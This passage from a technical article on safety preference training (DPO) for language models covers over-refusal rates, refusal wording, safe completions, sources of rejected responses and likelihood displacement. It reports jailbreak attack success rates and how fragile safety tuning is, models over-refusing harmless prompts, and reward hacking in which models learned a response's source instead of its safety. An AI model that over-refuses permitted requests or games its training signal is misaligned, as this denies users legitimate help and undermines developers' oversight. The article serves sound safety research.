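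The comparison between large and small models is also uncertain, because the team trained the large models with a learning rate ten times as high and a batch size eight times as large. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B had the same settings, so the difference between those two is better evidence that over-refusal depends on the model family.

The team counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so an answer that apologises and then helps counts as a refusal. Other results suggest that Llama-3.1-70B's writing style did change. Its accuracy on multiple-choice tests held steady, but its written answers scored much lower on ROUGE, which measures the word sequences they share with reference answers. A change in style can lower that score even when the facts are still correct.

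Guan and colleagues used another language model to identify refusals and found the same dependence on the model. The table gives results for the 5,406 filtered pairs, with over-refusal measured on XSTest:

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.9% | 0.3% | 47.6% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
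| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.7% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.2% |

The smallest model became almost immune to this jailbreak but refused more than two thirds of the harmless prompts. Llama-3.1-8B gained just as much protection without any increase in over-refusal. Safety tuning can therefore lower the attack success rate without making a model refuse more harmless prompts, but a developer can't tell in advance whether over-refusal will increase.

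The protection was also fragile. When Guan and colleagues fine-tuned the three models on ordinary instructions, their average ASR under a role-play jailbreak rose from 2.7% to 43.6%, while over-refusal fell from 27.7% to 17.5%. ASR rose by less than three points in Llama-3.1-8B but went from 6.7% to 86.9% in Qwen2.5-14B.

### Triples on harmless prompts

The usual remedy for over-refusal is to add triples on harmless prompts, with a refusal as the rejected response. The toy model with two weights shows what this can cost. Suppose that training alternates between the scam letter triple and a triple that rewards explaining how to recognise a scam letter. The table gives the change in the gap between refusing and helping, so a positive number means more refusal:

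| Prompt | Step on the scam letter | Step on the harmless question | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the scam letter | +0.10 | -0.05 | +0.05 |
| Write a fraudulent email from a bank | +0.07 | -0.03 | +0.04 |
| Explain how to recognise a scam letter | +0.05 | -0.05 | 0 |

The harmless triple removes the over-refusal but also cancels half the progress on the scam letter, so the model takes longer to learn to refuse. If the directions of the steps stayed the same, ten pairs of steps would still add 0.5 to the gap on the letter and leave the gap on the harmless question unchanged. This works because the two triples push the model in different directions, which requires a model that can distinguish the prompts.

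*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) compared the internal representations of prompts and found that wrongly refused ones lie in the region between harmful and harmless requests. Triples with prompts from this region should therefore be the most useful for reducing over-refusal. A triple that rewards answering a question about cake recipes does little to correct the boundary between what the model refuses and what it answers, because the question is far from that boundary.

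According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's safety training for Llama 3 included borderline prompts, which resemble adversarial ones but call for a helpful answer. The team put both kinds in its DPO data and ran several experiments to find the best ratio of adversarial, borderline and general helpfulness examples. They judged each mixture by the resulting rates of safety policy violations and false refusals.

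Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite, advising developers not to mix safe data with unsafe data, but they didn't test harmless lookalikes with a refusal as the rejected response. In the experiment described in their appendix, they replaced 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the harmful prompts with examples from Infinity-Preference, a general preference dataset. Every mixture was less safe than the harmful data alone. They measured only ASR, not whether the mixtures reduced over-refusal.

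Their experiment supports the narrower rule that general preference data is a poor substitute for safety triples. It gives no reason to leave out borderline prompts, and the heavy over-refusal of RealSafe-R1, which was trained on harmful prompts alone, shows the risk of doing so.

Other teams routinely mix safe and unsafe prompts. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, used 10,000 safe and 10,000 unsafe queries from PKU-SafeRLHF in work on a modified DPO loss. An equal split doesn't guarantee that over-refusal will be fixed, because the rejected response to a safe query in such a dataset may just be a worse answer, which teaches the model about quality but little about refusing. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of how language models decline to answer, notes that preference training can reduce or cause over-refusal,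 depending on the balance of the data.

The best starting point is probably a set of mostly harmful prompts, with enough borderline triples to keep over-refusal stable. No published ratio suits every model, so the developer needs to measure both protection and over-refusal as the number of triples grows. To test whether the borderline triples help, the developer can train the same model with and without them, keeping the number of harmful triples constant.

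### What the preferred response should say

Over-refusal also depends on the wording of the refusals. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split typical safety answers into a stock refusal, such as "I can't help with that", and a reason for it. They fine-tuned base models with SFT on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the structure of the answers to the harmful requests. The table gives the share of test prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered. OKTest, like XSTest, contains harmless prompts with alarming words.

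| Training answer to harmful requests | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal alone | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Stock refusal, then reason | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Reason, then stock refusal | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| Reason alone | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Reason that names the request | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

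Removing the stock refusal from the training responses and keeping only the reasons greatly reduced over-refusal. The model became slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests from MaliciousInstruct, but it did no worse on four sets of jailbreak-style prompts. Its average rate of harmful compliance on those four sets was 20% after training on reasons alone, 21% with both reasons and stock refusals, and 25% with stock refusals alone.

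The stock phrase seems to do harm because it is always the same. When Kim and Kim put a cheerful "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, the model answered only 44% of the harmless XSTest prompts, even though the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. With 15 different refusal openings instead of one, it answered 55%. This fits the evidence on shallow alignment, because a fixed opening is easy to learn and the model can attach it to alarming words regardless of what the user wants.

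In another test, they added the stock refusal only to training answers for requests that contained a particular word. When that word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" prompts that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. The effect was weaker for "kill", with the share falling from 82% to 76%, or three prompts out of 50.

These experiments used SFT, so they don't show what would happen with triples. DPO could make the problem worse, since every triple with the same stock phrase pushes the model towards the same opening. Varied refusals that explain what is wrong with each request are a sensible choice for the preferred response. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues made a similar choice when they favoured Mistral's fuller answers over Phi's short ones, although they didn't test the difference.

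An answer that describes the dangers without stating a refusal may leave the user unsure whether the model has declined or misunderstood. Giving the reason first and the refusal at the end avoids this confusion, and in this experiment it still caused much less over-refusal than starting with the refusal. A developer could also combine the reason and the refusal in one sentence specific to each request, so that no phrase repeats across the dataset.

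### Partial help instead of refusal

Some requests have both harmless and harmful uses, and neither a full answer nor a refusal suits them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its training to handle such requests. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full technical details when a question about igniting fireworks material sounded like engineering, but refused a blunter request for the same information. Its response depended on the user's apparent intent, which a user can disguise.

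Safe completion judges the answer instead. In the SFT stage, the model learns to choose between three kinds of response: a direct answer to a harmless request, general guidance without operational detail, or a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, it receives the reward

$$r=h\cdot s$$

where $h$ is a score for helpfulness and $s$ a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes useful warnings and alternatives as well as doing what the user asked. For example, with invented scores, a detailed dangerous answer might have $h=0.9$ and $s=0$, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal with $h=0.1$ and $s=1$ earns 0.1, while safe general guidance with $h=0.6$ and $s=1$ earns 0.6. The model can't make up for a seriously unsafe answer by being more helpful.

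OpenAI compared safe completion with refusal training in two otherwise identical models. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, safe completion made answers to dual-use requests safer and kept safety similar on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, average helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice a higher one.

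The human ratings are therefore more convincing. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, reviewers who didn't know which model had written an answer rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. However, the company was testing its own method, and its automatic grader marked slightly more of the safe-completion model's answers as unsafe when requests for illicit help were malicious. Yuan and colleagues suggest that these extra failures were less severe.

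OpenAI used SFT and reinforcement learning, not DPO, but a developer could express the same preferences in triples. For a dual-use prompt, the preferred response would give general guidance. One triple could reject a response with dangerous details and another could reject a bare refusal, so training would discourage both. *Know Your Limits* proposes a related extension that ranks several degrees of declining instead of comparing only two responses.

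Such triples are harder to build than ones that teach ordinary refusals. A guard model that only labels answers as safe or unsafe can't rank two safe answers by helpfulness, and a little extra detail may turn acceptable guidance into dangerous instructions. Partial help was also rare when *DUAL-Bench* (2025) tested finished models that handle both images and text. The GPT-5 family had the highest average rate of safe completion, at 7.9%, and its best model reached 12.9%.

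## Should the rejected response come from the model itself?

There are good reasons to use a model's own unsafe answers as the rejected responses, but the source of the preferred responses may matter more. In the most detailed experiment on this question, models became safest when they wrote both responses themselves. Pairing a model's own answers with better ones from GPT-4o gave some of the worst results.

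### Where rejected responses come from

Developers have four main sources:

- The model they are training. They sample its answers to harmful prompts and keep the unsafe ones, which makes these on-policy responses.
- A copy of that model that someone has made compliant.
- Other models. Olmo 3 took many of its rejected responses from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B.
- Published preference datasets, in which people have compared pairs of responses.

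In these datasets, models usually wrote the responses and people labelled them. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the responses in Anthropic's harmlessness data to a model with 52 billion parameters, and those in PKU-SafeRLHF to several versions of the Alpaca model. A developer who uses such a dataset to train any other model is therefore training it on other models' responses.

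Recent recipes often take both responses from the model itself. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), each SFT model writes several candidate answers and a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scores them. The best answer becomes the preferred response and the worst becomes the rejected one. For safety prompts, gpt-oss-120b scores each answer's safety from 1 to 5. The developers keep a pair only if the best answer scores above 3 and the worst scores at least one point lower. They also drop pairs in which one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. An answer that scores 4 can still become the rejected response if another scores 5, so a rejected response isn't always unsafe.

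### Why the model's own answers should teach more

Suppose a model responds to the scam letter request with its usual letter about 80% of the time, a refusal about 20% of the time, and a letter in another model's style once in a million tries. Real letters vary in wording, so this example counts all versions of the usual letter as a single response.

Training on a triple whose rejected response is the other model's letter could make that letter a thousand times less likely. With a beta of 0.1 and no change in the refusal's probability, the scaled margin would rise to 0.69 and the loss would fall from 0.693 to 0.406. But this would free less than a millionth of the total probability, so the model would still write its usual letter 80% of the time.

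A triple that rejects the usual letter could lower the loss by the same amount, but the letter's probability would then fall from 80% to 0.08%, which would change what users see.

This argument has two limits. In a real network, making one scam letter less likely also makes similar letters less likely, so a rejected response that the model didn't write can still be useful. And training against the model's usual scam letter can shift probability to a differently worded scam letter instead of a refusal. A developer can address this second problem by sampling new answers after training and using the unsafe ones as rejected responses in another round.

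Early evidence from safety data supports using fresh answers. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning method commonly used in RLHF. PPO trains on new answers from the current model throughout. DPO reached a safety rate comparable to PPO's when the researchers replaced the existing preference pairs with new answers from their SFT model, ranked by a reward model. Because this also changed the preferred responses and the labels, the result doesn't show how much the new rejected responses contributed.

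Training only on the current model's own answers can also cause problems. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), one model rewrites prompts to provoke unsafe answers while another learns to answer safely. The paper reports that training was significantly more stable when it could also use off-policy samples, which come from a source other than the current model.

### Seven ways of building pairs

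Wang and colleagues compared sources of preference data on six base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They trained each model with SFT on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, then with DPO on 10,000 pairs. Every DPO run used the same PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, and only the method of building the pairs changed.

Three of the methods used a reward model to pick the best and worst answers from a pool. Depending on the method, the pool contained several answers from the model in training, answers from all six small models, or answers from 11 models including GPT-4o and four larger open models. A fourth method used the dataset's original human-labeled pairs. The other three always used the model's own answer as the rejected response and took the preferred one from GPT-4o, a larger open model or the dataset.

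To measure safety, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score each model's answers to 100 AdvBench prompts from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Only a score of 5 counted as a successful attack. The averages in the last column are simple means of the six ASR values:

| Preferred / rejected response | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B v0.1 | Mistral-7B v0.3 | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
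| Own best / own worst | 10% | 16% | 1% | 3% | 27% | 29% | 14.3% |
| Best / worst from 11 models | 25% | 30% | 4% | 5% | 30% | 39% | 22.2% |
| Dataset / dataset | 22% | 27% | 4% | 25% | 35% | 41% | 25.7% |
| Best / worst from six small models | 39% | 26% | 3% | 17% | 45% | 40% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o / own | 53% | 56% | 30% | 52% | 66% | 66% | 53.8% |
| Larger open model / own | 47% | 50% | 33% | 62% | 69% | 68% | 54.8% |
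| Dataset / own | 51% | 64% | 31% | 56% | 69% | 68% | 56.5% |

Pairs from the model alone gave the lowest ASR in all six models. With only 100 prompts, small differences such as 3% against 5% could easily be chance, but the gap between the top four rows and the bottom three is too large to be chance. Wang and colleagues reported the same pattern when they repeated the comparison with 10,000 prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

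The "dataset / dataset" and "dataset / own" rows of the table use the same preferred responses and differ only in the rejected ones. Replacing the dataset's rejected response with the model's own answer raised the ASR in every model, from an average of 25.7% to 56.5%. This is the opposite of what the on-policy argument predicts. Wang and colleagues conclude that mixing sources raised the ASR, and that the two responses in a pair should come from similar distributions.

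However, the table also fits a simpler explanation. In each of the four safer methods, a person or a reward model had compared the two responses. In the three less safe methods, the model's own answer automatically became the rejected response, and the paper mentions no check that it was unsafe. These models had already been trained on 50,000 safety examples, so some of their answers were probably good refusals, and rejecting a good refusal teaches a model to refuse less.

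The paper describes versions of the GPT-4o and larger-model pairings in which a reward model chooses the best and worst responses. Results for those versions would help separate the effect of the source from that of the labels, but the paper's full table of safety results omits them, along with the models' ASR before DPO. Without that baseline, an ASR of 53% could mean that DPO made Llama-2-7B less safe, or only that it failed to make the model much safer.

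The ranking of methods also depends on the judge. Wang and colleagues also measured ASR by searching responses for a fixed list of refusal phrases. By that measure, Llama-2-7B trained on its own pairs had an ASR of 66%, compared with 10% when GPT-4o was the judge, and the pool of 11 models gave the lowest or joint lowest ASR for all six models. GPT-4o is probably the better judge here, because a phrase list misses unusual refusals. In one of the paper's examples, the model trained on its own pairs declined by calling the instruction inappropriate for the platform.

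Tests of general ability would not have revealed these differences in safety. When Wang and colleagues applied the same seven methods to general prompts, each model's average score on five benchmarks varied by no more than two points across the methods. Despite the similar averages, Mistral-7B v0.3 scored ten points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when trained on GPT-4o's answers paired with its own than when trained on the original pairs.

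### Why a near-zero loss was a bad sign

With the GPT-4o pairs, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps. With pairs from the model alone, it stayed fairly high and declined slowly. Yet the GPT-4o pairs led to a much higher ASR.

A pair with near-zero loss also barely changes the model. When the loss on a pair is 0.01, its gradient weight is about 0.01, a fiftieth of its starting weight. Three passes over 10,000 pairs in batches of 8 take 3,750 steps, so the GPT-4o pairs gave little further signal for most of the training.

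Wang and colleagues suspected that the models were learning to recognise who wrote a response rather than whether it was safe. They call this reward hacking, meaning that a model improves its training score without achieving what the developer wanted. To test how easily the responses could be told apart, they trained a linear classifier to label each one as preferred or rejected. It separated GPT-4o's answers from the model's own with almost no overlap. When both responses came from the model, the classifier's scores for preferred and rejected responses overlapped much more.

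They then compared the classifier's loss with ASR across all the models and datasets. ASR was high when the pairs were very easy to separate. It was lowest at moderate difficulty and rose again when the classifier could hardly tell the responses apart, perhaps because those pairs contained little consistent information about safety.

This correlation doesn't show that easy separation makes a model unsafe. A refusal and a finished scam letter are easy to tell apart because their content differs, and a model that learned this difference would have learned something useful. The test can't distinguish differences in content from differences in writing style.

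Wang and colleagues tried to find the shortcut by removing three obvious differences between the dataset's preferred responses and the model's own answers, one at a time:

| Change to the "dataset / own" pairs | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Similar average length for preferred and rejected responses | 49% |
| Stray markers, speaker labels and list symbols removed | 60% |
| Only pairs with equal relevance to the prompt | 53% |

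None of these changes solved the problem. The models may have used a subtler difference in style, or several differences together. Faulty labels would also explain this failure, since none of the changes would stop a good refusal from becoming the rejected response.

### When DPO behaves like supervised fine-tuning

A theoretical result also seems to count against on-policy rejected responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, studied DPO with a fixed set of preferred responses and rejected responses sampled afresh from the current model. They proved that its gradient is then approximately

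$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\big]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]\Big)$$

The first term inside the brackets is the SFT loss on the preferred responses. The second penalizes moving away from the reference model. The rejected responses have no separate term.

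They drop out because the probabilities of all responses sum to one. If the rejected responses are random samples from the model, their average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

For example, suppose a model refuses a prompt 80% of the time and complies 20% of the time. Rejecting a compliant answer raises the gap between refusing and complying by 0.8 units, and rejecting a refusal lowers it by 0.2 units, because each change is proportional to the probability of the other response. Compliant answers make up 20% of the samples and refusals 80%, so the average change is $0.2\times0.8-0.8\times0.2=0$.

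Safety triples usually avoid this cancellation because the developer keeps only the unsafe answers. In the example, every rejected response then pushes the gap up by 0.8 units. More generally, the average gradient of the unsafe samples is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\big|\;y\text{ is unsafe}\big]=\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\text{unsafe}\mid x)$$

so subtracting it directly lowers the model's total probability of giving an unsafe answer. The theorem therefore applies to unfiltered samples, and gives developers a strong reason to filter them.

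The approximation also requires small differences in implicit reward, so the loss must stay near its starting value. It doesn't apply to training on the GPT-4o pairs in *More is Less*, where the loss quickly approached zero. And many safety datasets contain rejected responses that the developer sampled once, before training, so they gradually become off-policy as the model changes.

Pan and colleagues also derived the model that would minimise the DPO loss:

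$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of preferred and rejected responses in the dataset. With a beta of 0.1, if a response is twice as common among the preferred responses as among the rejected ones, its reference probability is multiplied by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, before rescaling. For a response that appears in neither distribution, the ratio is zero divided by zero, so the data doesn't determine how its probability should change. Pan and colleagues use a related argument to show that the dataset needs to include high-quality preferred responses. The same reasoning suggests that it should also include the kinds of unsafe answers the model gives.

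Their experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had been through SFT. For each prompt, a reward model ranked five responses. The table gives the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation, after training on UltraFeedback prompts. The model's win rate before DPO was 12.7%.

| Quality of the response that varies | Preferred varies, rejected is the worst | Rejected varies, preferred is the best |
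|---|---|---|
| Worst | – | 36.5% |
| Low | 25.8% | 34.5% |
| Medium | 26.7% | 34.2% |
| High | 30.9% | 33.6% |
| Best | 36.5% | – |

Improving the preferred responses raised the win rate by almost 11 points, while changing the quality of the rejected responses moved it by about 3. In another comparison, Pan and colleagues kept the preferred responses identical and chose worse rejected responses, which added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

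In a direct test of the theorem, DPO with fresh rejected responses reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for further SFT on the preferred responses alone. On a smaller set of prompts from Open Assistant 2, the rates were 19.0% and 18.7%. These results agree with the theory, though the two methods used different learning rates.

A final experiment mixed some of the model's own answers into the data. When 10% of the pairs included one, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, and 20% gave about the same result. With poorer preferred responses, the gain was two points at most. However, the model's answer became the preferred response whenever it scored higher than the original one, so the gain may not have come from better rejected responses.

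None of these experiments measured refusal or tested jailbreaks. A rejected response in general conversation is often a weaker attempt at the same task, while in a safety triple it shows the behaviour the developer wants to prevent. In *SecAlign*'s tests on hidden instructions, adding such a rejected response made a large difference.

### Why did Egida work?

The Egida triples combined refusals from other models with the target model's own unsafe answers, and ASR still fell on unfamiliar topics and attack styles. At first sight this contradicts *More is Less*, where similar combinations did badly. But the experiments differed in several ways:

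| | Mixed pairs in *More is Less* | Egida |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Base models after SFT | Finished chat models, already trained with SFT and DPO |
| Rejected responses | The model's own answers, with no stated safety check | The model's own answers that a guard model had labelled unsafe |
| Preferred responses | GPT-4o, a larger open model or the dataset | Refusals from Mistral 7B or Phi 3 Small |
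| Number of pairs | 10,000 | 2,153 to 6,410 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000005 | 0.0000001 for small models, 0.000001 for large ones |
| Test | 100 AdvBench prompts | Jailbreaks in unfamiliar styles, on unfamiliar topics |
| Judge | GPT-4o | Llama-Guard-3-8B |
| Comparison | Other ways of building pairs | The same model before training |

The difference in the last row may explain most of the contradiction. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues showed that their mixed pairs made models safer than before, but didn't test refusals the models had written themselves. Wang and colleagues showed that mixed pairs did worse than other pairs, but didn't report whether the models had become safer than before. Training on mixed pairs could therefore make a model safer and still do worse than training on other pairs.

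If the contradiction is real, the safety checks seem the most likely explanation. A guard model checked both responses in every Egida pair, and the researchers also reviewed the preferred responses by hand. The checks were necessary because Mistral 7B gave unsafe answers to 21% of the plain requests in the dataset. Egida's pairs therefore contrasted refusing with complying much more consistently than unchecked pairs could.

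The starting models could matter too. A finished chat model already refuses many requests, so another model's refusal may be closer to what it would write. Learning GPT-4o's style may be a larger change for a base model that has only had SFT.

Egida's small models also trained on fewer pairs and at a fifth of the learning rate used in *More is Less*, which would limit how far they could drift towards another model's style. But Egida's large models used a higher rate than the models in *More is Less* and still improved. Their larger batches make a direct comparison difficult, but a low learning rate can't be the whole explanation.

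The ASR values are not directly comparable because the two papers use different tests and judges. Neither paper tests any of these explanations. The most useful experiment would keep Egida's prompts and unsafe answers and compare refusals from another model with refusals from the model itself.

Bilibili came close to this experiment when it compared human-written refusals with the Index model's own, since the rejected response apparently came from the model itself in both cases. Li and colleagues preferred the model's own refusals but published no refusal rates. Meta-SecAlign's agent also did better when trained on its own responses than on GPT-5's. Both results favour on-policy preferred responses, but neither shows where the rejected response should come from.

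A developer can get both benefits by sampling a refusal (with a system prompt if necessary) and an unsafe answer from the model, then checking that each has the right label.

### When the model gives few unsafe answers

A well-aligned model may produce very few unsafe answers to reject. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes this problem in a version of Mixtral trained to reason about safety policies before answering. When the researchers sampled several responses and ranked them, even the "rejected" reasoning followed the policies closely. It scored almost the same on average as the selected reasoning, so the pairs provided little training signal for DPO.

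More sampling can help. If a model gives an unsafe answer to a prompt 1% of the time, three samples will include at least one about 3% of the time, and 100 samples will include one about 63% of the time. But this takes a lot of computation, and the judge's mistakes become a serious problem. If the judge wrongly labels 2% of safe answers as unsafe, about two thirds of the answers it flags will be safe.

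Harder prompts can also elicit more unsafe answers, as the jailbreak styles did for Egida, and they focus training on the model's actual weaknesses. A plain request that the model already refuses reliably probably doesn't need its own triple.

The remaining options are less on-policy. A compliant copy of the model can answer almost any request, but the original model may never give those answers. Unsafe answers from other models have the same drawback, and the model may also learn to avoid their style rather than their unsafe content. A developer can check how likely the target model is to give a borrowed answer by measuring the average log-probability per token it assigns to that answer. A borrowed answer that scores far below the model's own unsafe answers is a poor choice, because training can make it less likely without changing what the model writes.

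## How different should the preferred and rejected responses be?

DPO can make a model less safe even when the developer is training it only to refuse. Razin and colleagues tried to use DPO to make two chat models refuse harmful requests more often, but both models refused them less often after training. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

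The triples were made with a standard method. Each model answered 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench twice, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred response. If both had the same label, the preferred response was the one that a general reward model scored higher. The models were already fairly safe, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts.

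One training prompt asked for an email inviting retired women to join a pyramid scheme. The preferred and rejected responses were both refusals from Llama, in nearly the same words. Llama wrote the email after training on the full dataset, which included this pair.

The drop in refusal rates seems to come from pairs in which both responses do the same thing, whether both refuse or neither does. When Razin and colleagues trained on only the pairs with two refusals, or only the pairs with two non-refusals, refusal rates dropped as they had with the full dataset. Breaking ties at random instead of with the reward model made little difference.

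The training also used a fairly aggressive learning rate, the highest that kept the loss stable and 50 times the rate Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used for their small Egida models. Razin and colleagues don't claim that this failure happens every time.

### Likelihood displacement with one token

Likelihood displacement occurs when the probability of preferred responses falls while the training loss improves. It is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good responses, such as a differently worded refusal, but Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if the probability goes to responses with the opposite meaning.

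They reproduced it in a very simple setting. A prompt asked whether the model would say a certain statement, and the model answered with one token. After a short round of SFT, they trained the model with DPO on a single prompt for 100 steps. They repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of tokens and kept the runs in which the loss fell steadily:

| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability | Opposite or doubtful tokens that gained |
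|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |

In the last row, the probability went to other spellings of "yes", so the model's answer hardly changed. The reversals in the other rows didn't last. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" gained 0.40 on average after five steps, but by step 25 most of the probability had moved to a lower-case "no". The experiment shows that displacement can happen with short responses and without conflicting examples, but it doesn't show that a model always settles on the opposite answer.

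### Why probability can move to the opposite answer

DPO directly pushes on only two logits at the token where the responses differ. But the model computes each token's logit as the dot product of that token's output vector with the same final activation vector, $h(x)$, so any change in $h(x)$ affects every token's logit.

For a pair of single tokens, Razin and colleagues show that the log-probability of any other token $z$ changes at a rate

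$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\;\propto\;e_z\cdot(e_+-e_-)+\text{constant}$$

where $e_+$, $e_-$ and $e_z$ are the output vectors of the preferred token, the rejected token and $z$, and the constant is the same for every such $z$. The tokens that gain most are those whose vectors point along the difference between the two.

Suppose that the first coordinate of each output vector measures how affirmative a token is. "Never" is more negative than "No", so subtracting its vector from that of "No" gives a direction that points towards "Yes". In this invented example the output vectors stay fixed, and each step moves $h(x)$ by one unit along the difference, (1, 0):

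| Token | Output vector | Change in logit per step | Probability at the start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (-1, 1) | -1 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Never (rejected) | (-2, 1) | -2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Yes | (1, 1) | +1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.77 |

"No" goes from 5 to 39 times as likely as "Never", so the DPO loss falls at each step, even though "Yes" becomes the most likely answer.

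Real output vectors have thousands of coordinates, but the measurements fit this explanation. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" had a component of 0.16 along the vector for "No" and 3.14 perpendicular to it, so moving along the difference meant moving very little in the direction of "No". Razin and colleagues also prove that if training changed only the output vectors and not $h(x)$, the preferred token's probability could never fall.

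If the preferred and rejected responses both refuse the request, as with "No" and "Never", the difference between them carries almost no information about whether to refuse. Training the model to prefer one over the other can make other answers more likely, including compliant ones.

Displacement can also spread between triples. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that an update also changes the probability of other responses with similar meanings. With many triples, these changes interfere with each other, and the paper suggests that this may be another cause of displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) observed displacement on test data as well as training data, so it isn't just a result of memorising the training pairs.

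### The CHES score

For longer responses, displacement also depends on the activations at every token. Razin and colleagues turned this into the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which estimates how much displacement a triple will cause. To compute it, add up the final activation vectors from which the model predicts each token of a response:

$$H^+=\sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|}h(x,y^+_{<k}),\qquad H^-=\sum_{k=1}^{|y^-|}h(x,y^-_{<k})$$

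The score is then

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H^+\cdot H^--\lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. Longer rejected responses tend to score higher regardless of their content, because activation vectors for different responses nearly always have a positive dot product. This is a problem for safety triples, where the rejected response is often much longer than the refusal. The length-normalised version of the score replaces each sum with an average.

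In this two-dimensional example, the preferred refusal has 10 tokens and an average activation of (3, 1):

| Rejected response | Tokens | Average activation | CHES | Length-normalised CHES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another refusal | 10 | (3, 2) | 1,100 - 1,000 = 100 | 11 - 10 = 1 |
| Compliant answer | 40 | (1, 3) | 2,400 - 1,000 = 1,400 | 6 - 10 = -4 |

The ordinary score wrongly ranks the compliant answer as riskier because it is longer. After normalisation, the second refusal scores higher.

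The CHES score simplifies the theory, which gives every pair of tokens its own coefficient. Razin and colleagues set all of these to 1, although only about 69% of the coefficients they measured were positive. The score still worked well in practice. They took groups of 512 triples with low to high CHES scores from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and trained a model on each group. The higher the scores, the further the preferred responses fell in probability, without exception. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict this displacement, so two responses can share much of their wording without causing it.

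### Filtering compared with an SFT term

Razin and colleagues tried three remedies for the drop in refusals. They kept only the 5% of triples with the lowest length-normalised scores, added an SFT loss on the preferred responses, or replaced the triples with human-labelled "gold" pairs of a refusal and a non-refusal from a range of models. The table gives the average change in the log-probability of the preferred responses:

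| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Effect on refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original triples | -59.2 | -48.1 | Large drop |
| Original triples with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| Filtered triples | -45.7 | -27.7 | Larger gain than with the SFT term |
| Gold triples | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |

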